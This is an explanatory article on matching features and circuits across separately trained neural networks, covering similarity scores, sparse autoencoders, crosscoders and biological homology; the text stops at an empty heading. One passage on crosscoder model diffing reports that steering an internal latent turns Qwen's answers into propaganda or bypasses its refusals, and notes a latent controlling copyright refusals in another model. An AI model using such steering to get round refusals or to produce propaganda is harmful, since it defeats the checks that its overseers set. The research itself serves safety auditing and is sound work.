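# Matching features across independently trained neural networks: similarity scores or several kinds of evidence

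## Features, circuits and the problem of matching them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what each part of a trained neural network computes. Most of its findings concern a single network. For example, a researcher might find a part of a language model that responds to mentions of a particular bridge, or a few parts that together continue a repeated phrase, and work out how they operate. A second network trained on the same task often has similar parts. But the parts aren't labeled, so researchers have to decide which part of one network corresponds to which part of the other. They disagree about how to do that and what evidence should count.

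### What is inside a network

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of units (many papers say "neurons"). A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The result is the unit's *activation* on that input. A ReLU unit with weights 1 and −1 and no bias has an activation of 2 on the inputs 3 and 1, and an activation of 0 on the inputs 1 and 3. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the network's outputs are good.

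The activations of a layer form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in that space, meaning a particular combination of units. Anthropic found a combination of units in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the input mentions or shows the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reported that this combination is active on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well as in English.

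A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced several circuits in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One unit in its middle layers detects cars. Its incoming weights make it activate more strongly for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Alongside ordinary units, a transformer has *attention heads*, which carry information from one token's position to another's. A simple example is a previous-token head, which copies information from each token to the one after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described how such a head forms a circuit with an "induction head" in a later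 layer. For example, a text might contain "Ada Lovelace" and, later, "Ada" again. The previous-token head records at the position of "Lovelace" that "Ada" came just before it. At the second "Ada", the induction head uses that record to locate "Lovelace" and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

Single units are often a poor guide to features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one unit in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely reason is that the network represents more features than it has units, and so gives each feature its own mixture of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of the first as a sum:

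$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a learned direction of length one, and the non-negative number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of that direction in $\mathbf{x}$. Training penalises the SAE for both bad reconstructions and large values of $f_i$, so only a few of the $f_i$ are nonzero on any one input. A direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ together with the rule for computing $f_i$ is a *latent*, and the full set of latents is a *dictionary*. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 units, including one that is active on Arabic script.

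Many papers call the latents themselves features, but the distinction is useful because a latent depends on the SAE's training as well as on what is in the network. Training the network and training the SAE both involve random choices, such as the starting weights, and the *seed* is the number that fixes them. Retraining with only the seed changed produces a separately trained network or a separately trained dictionary.

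### Why unit numbers carry no meaning

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Hidden unit 1 computes the first ReLU and feeds the output with weight 2. Hidden unit 2 computes the second and feeds the output with weight 5. On the inputs 3 and 1, unit 1 has an activation of 2, unit 2 has an activation of 0, and the output is 4. If the two units swap places, each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, then on the same inputs unit 1 has an activation of 0 and unit 2 has an activation of 2, but the output is still 4. The swap leaves the output unchanged for every other input too, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. However, activity in unit 1, which meant that $x_1$ was the larger input before the swap, now means that $x_2$ is.

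This is *permutation symmetry*. The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in 512! ways, a number with 1,167 digits, and every ordering gives the same function. The symmetry also holds in deeper networks. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the rule for a network with many layers. If the matrix $P_l$ reorders the units of layer $l$, the layer's weights change from $W_l$ to $P_l W_l P_{l-1}^{\top}$ and its biases from $b_l$ to $P_l b_l$. The left factor, $P_l$, moves each unit's incoming weights along with the unit, and the right factor, $P_{l-1}^{\top}$, adjusts for any reordering of the previous layer.

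Training from a random start does not favour any particular ordering of units. If unit 7 in one network detects wheels, any wheel detector in another network could be at a different number. The same is true of attention heads. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that even when two models share an architecture and training data, there is no intrinsic reason to expect a given head number within a layer to do the same job in both. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that two SAEs can also learn the same dictionary of latents but list it in a different order.

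Reordering units is also the mildest change one can make to a network without changing its function. In a ReLU network, one can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. One can also add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, which can then respond to anything. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how much freedom this leaves in networks with one hidden layer. They summarised each network by a table of inner products between its activation vectors, with one entry for each pair of inputs. Such tables are a common way to describe internal geometry, and reordering the units doesn't change them. For the XOR task (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on), they gave examples of networks with surplus units that compute exactly the same function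 but have nearly uncorrelated tables. These are toy networks, and Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the freedom disappears if one selects the solution with the smallest weights. Still, the result shows that two networks can look quite different inside even when their behaviour is identical.

### Three kinds of comparison

Work on matching tends to run together three situations that differ a good deal in difficulty.

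In the easiest case there is only one network. Researchers freeze it, train two SAEs on the same layer from different seeds, and ask which latents recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with 96 SAEs on a single layer of the language model GPT-2. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did it with two vision networks, training five SAEs in each of three settings. All the directions lie in one activation space, so researchers can compare them directly using the *decoder cosine*, the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 when they point the same way. Even so, the dictionaries differ. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share of latents with a match in a same-sized dictionary from another seed fell from 91.8% in dictionaries of 512 latents to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768.

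Comparing features is harder across two networks that have the same design and training data but different seeds. Their activation vectors have the same number of dimensions, so we can compute the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other, but the number need not mean anything, because the vector that runs through a transformer from layer to layer has no preferred axes. If we rotate the whole space and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the network computes the same function, apart from some details of normalisation.

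McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested how much this matters in practice with nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m, trained from different seeds. From the third of the six layers onward, an SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than predicting the average activation would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies' activations, the same SAE recovered between 85% and 99% of the variance. This shows that the two spaces are alike overall, but not which parts correspond, because even after the rotation an average latent's activity on the two copies correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

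The cosine usually cannot be computed when the architectures differ. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared pairs of models such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, whose activation vectors have 512 and 768 entries respectively. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared transformers with Mamba language models, which have no attention heads to match. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) covers 162 trained vision models.

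To compare features across networks, researchers need what Bricken and colleagues call "model-independent ways to represent a feature". They usually run both networks on the same inputs and describe each part by the list of its activations. These lists can be compared even if they come from different spaces. For language models, this is simplest when both divide text into the same tokens, and Lan and colleagues compared only such pairs.

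Much of the evidence on matching nevertheless comes from dictionaries trained on one fixed network, probably partly because an SAE is small, whereas a second language model requires another full training run. The 96 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, were all trained on the same GPT-2 model. A latent's recurrence in nearly all of them is good evidence that it is not an accident of the SAE's seed, but does not show whether another GPT-2, trained independently, would contain the same feature.

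### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues made the deliberately bold claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This is the *universality hypothesis*. Their evidence, which they called "anecdotal", was that detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture had turned up in four vision networks of different design. They also recognized that such evidence could mislead, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same photographs without being the same feature. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) compares the recurrence of features to convergent evolution, through which bats and dolphins separately acquired echolocation.

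Whether an explanation found in one network can be reused in the next depends on whether the universality hypothesis holds. This matters because analyzing a circuit by hand is slow. If universality holds in a strong form, Olah and colleagues suggest, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up the entries in each new model. If it mostly fails, they suggest, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) add in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that, in that case, detailed manual study would make less sense than automated methods aimed at higher-level representations.

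Gurnee and colleagues also measured how far the hypothesis holds for single units. They chose favourable conditions, using five models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. They correlated the activations of every pair of units over 100 million tokens, subtracted the correlation that a randomly rotated layer would give, and counted a unit as universal if the excess was above 0.5. Between 1% and 5% of units passed. These few units may be disproportionately important, since *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing such units significantly worsens a model's predictions. Latents match more closely than units do. For two small transformers trained from different seeds, Bricken and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.72 between a latent and its closest partner in the other dictionary, against 0.46 for units.

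To get each of these figures, the researchers paired each part with the candidate that correlated with it best. A different matching rule could pair the parts differently and lead to a different conclusion about universality. There are four main views on what the rule should be.

On the similarity-score view, a part of one network corresponds to whichever part of the other scores highest on some measure of similarity. Lan and colleagues, for example, pair each latent with the one whose activations correlate most strongly with its own. Another view is that several kinds of evidence should count together. Trott lists function, position, time of appearance in training, relations to other parts and configuration in weight space. Biologists similarly weigh several kinds of evidence when they judge a bat's wing and a human arm to be homologous, that is, the same structure inherited from a common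 ancestor. On the causal view, only effects matter, so two latents correspond if ablating either one (subtracting its contribution from the activations) changes the network's output in nearly the same way. Li uses this test. The most sceptical view is that a single feature may have no exact counterpart, because the subspace that many directions span together can recur even when the individual directions do not. Gerasimov and colleagues found this for the latents that fail to reappear.

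## The case for maximising a similarity score

On the similarity-score view, matching two networks is an optimisation problem. Researchers choose a score for how alike two parts are, compute it for every candidate pair, and accept the pairing with the highest score.

### From correlations to a pairing

The most common choice is the correlation between activations. Researchers run both networks on the same $n$ inputs and record every unit's activation on every input. If unit $i$ of network A has activation $a_i(t)$ on input $t$, and unit $j$ of network B has activation $b_j(t)$, their correlation is

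$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i(t)-\bar a_i)\,(b_j(t)-\bar b_j)}{\sigma_{a_i}\,\sigma_{b_j}}$$

where the bars denote averages over the inputs and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them. Dividing by the standard deviations makes the unit's scale irrelevant, which is convenient because the scale of a ReLU unit is arbitrary.

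Suppose that each network has three units, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **A3** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Several methods can turn the table into a pairing. *Nearest-neighbour matching* pairs each unit of A with the unit of B that has the highest correlation with it. Here it matches both A1 and A2 to B1 and leaves B2 unmatched. *Greedy matching* takes the largest entry, crosses out its row and column, and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 (0.90) and A3 with B3 (0.60), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.20), for a total of 1.70. *One-to-one matching* chooses the complete pairing with the largest total. It pairs A1 with B2 (0.80), A2 with B1 (0.85) and A3 with B3 (0.60), for a total of 2.25. Moving A1 from B1 to B2 lowers its correlation by only 0.10 and frees B1 for A2, whose correlation rises by 0.65.

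Three units can be paired in six ways, which are easy to check. A layer of 512 units has 512! pairings, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. The algorithm assigns a number to each row and column so that no entry in the table exceeds the sum of its row's and column's numbers. A one-to-one pairing uses each row and column exactly once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all these numbers. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until some pairing reaches that limit, and that pairing must be the best. In the example, the row numbers 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60 and the column numbers 0.10, 0 and 0 satisfy the condition. They add up to 2.25, so no pairing can have a higher total.

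Most studies also set a cutoff, below which a pair doesn't count as a match. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a study of language models with some of their weights removed, uses 0.7 as its main cutoff. It reports separate match rates for nearest-neighbour matching, greedy matching and *mutual* nearest neighbours, where each of the two latents must be the other's best match. In the table above, a cutoff of 0.7 leaves two of A's three units matched under nearest-neighbour matching, but only one under the greedy and mutual rules. One-to-one matching also leaves two matched, but A1 has a different partner.

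The right matching rule depends on how features are distributed over the parts, which the table doesn't show. If every feature has exactly one part in each network, A2's strong correlation with B1 is a reason to look elsewhere for A1's partner, as one-to-one matching does. If A1 and A2 are instead two halves of something that network B represents with a single unit (feature splitting), both belong with B1, and one-to-one matching forces A1 into a wrong match.

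### Four image classifiers

This way of comparing networks goes back to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). They trained four AlexNet image classifiers from different random starts, and the four reached nearly identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Using a standard validation set of photographs, they calculated the correlation between every unit in a layer of one network and every unit in the same layer of another. In the first five layers, each unit is a small detector that the network applies at every position in the image, so they calculated those correlations across positions as well as images.

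They used both nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching. They name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for the one-to-one step, while later work generally uses the Hungarian algorithm. Both methods gave the same partner for most units, especially those with high correlations. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, and the image patches that activated the two units most strongly looked nearly the same. The worst pairs had correlations near 0.3.

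Where the two rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that this could happen when one network uses six units to cover some range of inputs, such as human faces, and the other uses five. One-to-one matching would then pair five of the six sensibly and leave the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

The share of units with no counterpart above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. One-to-one correspondence was common near the input and rare in the middle of the network, even though the networks had the same design and training data. Li and colleagues also tried predicting each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. A good prediction took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the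 second. The method worked poorly in the deeper layers, for reasons they couldn't identify.

Correlation detects only linear relations. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, whatever the form of the relation. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. This check is fairly limited, but it suggests that the choice between these two measures makes little difference for the clearest pairs.

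### Scores for whole layers

Another family of similarity scores compares two layers as wholes, without pairing their units. Let $X$ be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the corresponding table for the other layer. Both tables are centred so that every column has mean zero.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) starts from the inner products between rows, $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$. Each is a square table with one entry for every pair of inputs. In its simplest form, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

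$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{s,t} K_{st}L_{st}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} K_{st}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} L_{st}^2}}$$

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) instead computes the distance $D_{st} = \lVert x_s - x_t\rVert$ between every pair of rows in each layer, then takes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. RSA is high when pairs of inputs that are far apart in one layer are also far apart in the other.

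*Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) first discards the directions in which each layer's activations vary least. It then finds the two weighted sums, one of $X$'s remaining directions and one of $Y$'s, that correlate most strongly. It repeats this step to find further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation across the $k$ pairs, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$.

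Reordering or rotating the units of either layer changes none of these scores. This helps when comparing networks that have no common axes, but it also means that a high score does not show which units correspond.

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared four similarity scores by how well they separated 35 vision models into families, such as convolutional networks and transformers. The measure of separation was the gap between the average similarity within families and between families, in units of the spread. RSA came out highest, at 3.95. The other three scores first fit a mapping from one layer to the other, and the more restrictive mappings did better. A soft version of one-to-one matching between units reached 3.59, a rotation 3.03, and an unrestricted linear map 2.02. These results favour strict matching, since a very flexible mapping can make almost any two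 networks look alike. But the test rests on the assumption that models of the same family ought to look more alike inside, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families sometimes converge.

### Matching latents in language models

Much of this carries over to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with latents in place of units. When both dictionaries come from the same network, researchers usually replace the correlation with the decoder cosine, but their criteria for a match vary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a latent as shared if its largest cosine with any latent in the other dictionary is at least 0.7, and lets several latents share a partner. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter test based on both of the vectors an SAE has for each latent, the encoder weights that compute its activation and the decoder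 direction that it adds to the reconstruction. It runs the Hungarian algorithm separately on each set of vectors, and counts a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines pass the cutoff.

Activations are usually the only thing one can compare directly across different models. Lan and colleagues wanted to know whether two models arrange their latents similarly in space, even if no single latent is exactly the same in both. They first pair the latents by best activation correlation. Then they build a table for each model, with one row per paired latent instead of one per input, and fill each row with that latent's decoder direction. They apply SVCCA and RSA to the two tables. A high score means that latents near each other in one model have partners that are similarly related in the other.

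They drop pairs whose strongest activations are on punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs that share no keyword among their top five tokens, and pairs where several latents have the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remain. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's language models, the remaining pairs had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same latents. Their RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. Both scores are far above chance, but the RSA score is much lower. SVCCA allows each space to be stretched to fit the other, whereas RSA requires the distances themselves to agree, so the arrangement seems to recur only loosely.

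Lan and colleagues also compared latents on particular topics. Between the fourth layer of Pythia-70m and the sixth layer of Pythia-160m, 24 pairs of latents about emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 when they shuffled the pairing. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, most topics also scored significantly higher than shuffled pairs, but latents about countries did not (0.39 against 0.17).

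These results support the pairing in a way that the correlations alone could not. The correlations came from activations, while the second stage used only the directions, so a bad pairing would have scored near zero there. But the result covers only the pairs that survived the filters, and the keyword filter is a second kind of evidence, although a crude one. Good correlations also didn't guarantee a good arrangement, since some sets of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only about 0.03.

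### Transformers and Mamba

Wang and colleagues asked how much of the similarity remains when the architecture changes. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information between tokens in a running state that it updates at each token. Both models had the same training data and use the same tokenizer. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of each model, 12 layers in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They then ran a million tokens through both models and compared every Pythia latent with every Mamba latent, about 174 billion pairs, to find each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba.

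The average of these best correlations was 0.681. To interpret this number, Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison under easier conditions:

| What Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia's latents | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model from another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |

Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity gave averages that would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time.

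Changing the model's seed lowered the average by 0.081, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by only another 0.044. Even when only the SAE was retrained, the average was well below 1, so much of the gap between Pythia and Mamba may come from the instability of SAEs rather than differences between the models. The pattern held for models of 2.8 billion parameters, where the three averages were 0.878, 0.847 and 0.792. For units, in contrast, the average between Pythia and Mamba was 0.291, and fewer than 15% of units had a correlation above 0.4.

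Individual latents vary widely around these averages. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. But when Wang and colleagues inspected pairs with correlations close to 1, they typically found latents for single tokens, such as a particular punctuation mark or word ending. It is unsurprising that two models share these, since both receive the same tokens as input. Latents for broader themes mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such latents can respond to the same theme but correlate only modestly because they are most active on different examples. Latents with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. A lower score can therefore indicate a more complex feature as well as a worse match, and Wang and colleagues concluded that they could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

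The score also depends on the direction of the search. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's latents gave 0.74, compared with 0.68 in the other direction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having more layers with simple latents. In a comparison of Pythia with RWKV, a third type of language model, the average was 0.61 in one direction and 0.49 in the other. A single similarity score for two models is hard to interpret if it depends this much on which model the search starts from.

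Wang and colleagues also looked for the induction circuit, which completes "Ada" with "Lovelace" after an earlier "Ada Lovelace". Correlations between latents don't show how parts work together, so they replaced activations along one path through Mamba with activations from an altered text and measured how much the prediction changed. A transformer stores the link between the two words at "Lovelace", whereas in Mamba a component that mixes neighbouring tokens stores the two words together one token later. The state in layer 17 then carries this record forward until "Ada" appears again. Wang and colleagues regard this as the same algorithm with a small shift in position, although they didn't quantify how similar the circuits are.

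### Learning the pairing during training

All of these studies train two dictionaries and then match them. A *crosscoder* instead learns one dictionary for both models at once, which *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes as a way to "sidestep matching by tying the dictionaries". Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Crosscoders are mainly used for *model diffing*, which means finding out how one model differs internally from another.

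Let $\mathbf{x}^A$ and $\mathbf{x}^B$ be the activations of models A and B on the same text. Latent $i$ has a single activation $f_i$, which the crosscoder computes from both, and two directions, $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$, one in each model's space. The reconstructions are

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A = \mathbf{b}^A + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B = \mathbf{b}^B + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B$$

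and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}^A-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{x}^B-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^B\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert\right)$$

The first two terms penalise bad reconstructions, and the third keeps most latents inactive. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the directions can have any length, and their lengths indicate which model uses the latent. Researchers classify a latent as shared if $\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert/(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert)$ is close to 0.5, as belonging only to A if it is close to 1, and as belonging only to B if it is close to 0. A shared latent is by construction active on the same inputs in both models, so this method uses the same criterion as correlation matching.

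Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The latents fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared. Almost all the shared latents had similar directions in the two models. These directions can be compared because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models start with the same axes. For a few thousand shared latents, however, the directions were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate further.

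### Why crosscoders favour shared latents

The proportion of shared latents is a biased measurement because the training objective favours sharing, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose that a latent reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 2 to the sparsity penalty in each model that uses it. Its net benefit is 3 if one model uses it and 6 if two models share it. The dictionary has room for a limited number of latents, so training will tend to fill it with shared ones.

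The objective's penalty works against this because it adds the lengths of the two directions. Extending a latent to a second model therefore increases the penalty as much as using it in the first. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, two directions of length 1 would add only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, instead of 2, which would favour shared latents. Adding the lengths removes that advantage, but latents still compete for space.

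Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data, where they knew the true features. When the dictionary had far more latents than there were features, shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often. When latents were scarce, the exclusive ones were active more often, apparently because each had to cover several features to be worth including. They saw the same pattern in real models, where exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and many responded to unrelated contexts. To correct this, they reserved some latents that must have the same direction in both models and gave these a lower penalty, so that they absorb most of what the models share.

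In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models separately from scratch and applied crosscoders to them. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared, although each latent's directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. They may be right, but the cosines are weak evidence, because two models trained from scratch have no common axes, so even the same feature would probably point in unrelated directions.

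### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) proposed a more direct fix, the *dedicated-feature crosscoder*, which divides its dictionary into three sets before training: one for model A, one for model B, and one for both. The crosscoder reconstructs A using only A's latents and the shared ones, and B using only B's latents and the shared ones. A latent in A's set can't reduce B's reconstruction error, so training doesn't push it to become a shared one.

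On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models, the new version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, as is probably the case with real models. It also generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it classed as exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this an acceptable tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

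They then compared two models with different architectures and tokens, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, by aligning stretches of text that both models had processed. They reserved 5% of the latents for exclusive use by a single model. One of Qwen's latents controlled alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Adding its direction to Qwen's activations (a technique called *steering*) turned its answers about Tiananmen Square into propaganda, and subtracting it made Qwen give a more truthful answer where it would normally refuse. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

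To check that such latents belonged to only one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to carry each latent's direction across. They then steered both models and had another language model rate how similar the effects were. The reserved latents got the top score for exclusivity more often than those a standard crosscoder had marked as most exclusive. The shared latents scored about the same under both methods, and reconstruction quality was also similar.

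Most of the latents in the exclusive sets didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method for screening and checking each candidate separately. The results also depended on the seed. In three runs that differed only in the seed, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in two. Even a confirmed exclusive latent shows only that the other model has no single direction with the same function, and that model could still have the concept.

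The reserved sets also fix in advance how many latents can be exclusive. If 5% of the dictionary is reserved for each model, the size of that set doesn't measure how different the models are. The method can still provide a list of candidate differences.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and tried to make every latent common to all models. They trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and training also rewards reconstructing one model's activations from another's latents. Half the time, a single model determines which latents are active, so that the dictionary still works when only one model is running.

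The common dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. When latents were selected separately for each model, the activations of the same latent in different models correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of latents from separate SAEs matched by best correlation. This is a fairer test than selecting latents jointly, which makes the activations agree partly by design. The result is good evidence that the four models can be described in common terms, but weaker evidence that the same features would turn up in each model if it were studied alone, because training explicitly rewarded agreement.

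### What speaks for the view

The main attraction of similarity scores is that every step is explicit. Once researchers have fixed the inputs, the measure, the matching rule and the cutoff, anyone can rerun the calculation and get the same pairing. Nobody has to judge whether two latents seem alike, which matters when there are too many to inspect. No human could have judged the 174 billion pairs that Wang and colleagues compared, and Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder sorted a million latents without a separate matching step.

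Researchers still have to choose the inputs, the measure, the rule and the cutoff, but a defender of the view can reply that these choices are open to inspection and that researchers can test how much depends on them. When Wang and colleagues doubled the size of their dictionaries, the average correlation between Pythia and Mamba rose only from 0.681 to 0.701. Running the models on computer code instead of general text raised it to 0.745. In both cases Mamba still scored slightly below the second Pythia model, as in the original comparison. An expert's impression that two features are the same is much harder to test in this way.

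The pairings also line up by layer depth, which the correlations did not take into account. Wang and colleagues allowed each Pythia latent to be matched with a latent in any of Mamba's 24 layers. The partners were mostly at about the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to have its partner around layer 8 in Mamba. If the scores reflected accidental similarities, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

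## How biologists decide that two structures correspond

A human arm and a bat's wing look different and do different jobs, but biologists regard them as the same structure. Each has one long bone above the elbow and two below it, followed by a group of small wrist bones and five digits. Biologists regard a bat's wing and a fly's wing as different structures, even though both are used for flying. A score based on what the parts do would wrongly rank the two wings as a better match than the arm and the bat's wing. Biologists have argued for about two centuries about what to rely on instead.

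### Homology, analogy and homoplasy

The British anatomist Richard Owen defined the terms *homologue* and *analogue* in 1843. A homologue is the "same organ in different animals", however much its shape and use vary. An analogue is a part that has the same function as a part of a different animal. *Homology*, Brigandt's essay on the history of the concept, quotes both definitions. Two parts can be both homologous and analogous, as the thigh bones of a cat and a dog are, because they are the same bone and have the same function.

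Owen wrote his definition 16 years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and it leaves open what makes two organs "the same". Biologists now call structures in two species homologous if both derive from the same structure in the species' common ancestor. *Homoplasy* is similarity that two species did not inherit from a common ancestor. It includes convergence, in which different starting points lead to similar results, and parallelism, in which similar starting points independently change in the same way.

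Whether two structures are homologous can depend on how biologists describe them. The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs, because both groups inherited forelimbs from their last common ancestor, but not as wings, because each group evolved flight separately.

Two genes are homologous if they share an ancestor, so homology has no degrees, although the evidence for it can be strong or weak. Fitch (2000) compares homology to pregnancy, and recommends writing "80% identity" instead of "80% homology" when two genes match at 80% of their positions. *“Homology” in Proteins and Nucleic Acids* (1987), a letter to the journal *Cell*, also objects to biologists using the word for mere similarity.

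Defining homology by descent doesn't give biologists a way to recognise it, because nobody can watch an ancestor's forelimb evolve into a wing. According to Brigandt, Darwin's successors kept using the criteria of earlier anatomists. They compared the positions and development of parts, and drew family trees only at the end. At first, common ancestry explained homologies that anatomists had already found.

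### Position, connections and embryos

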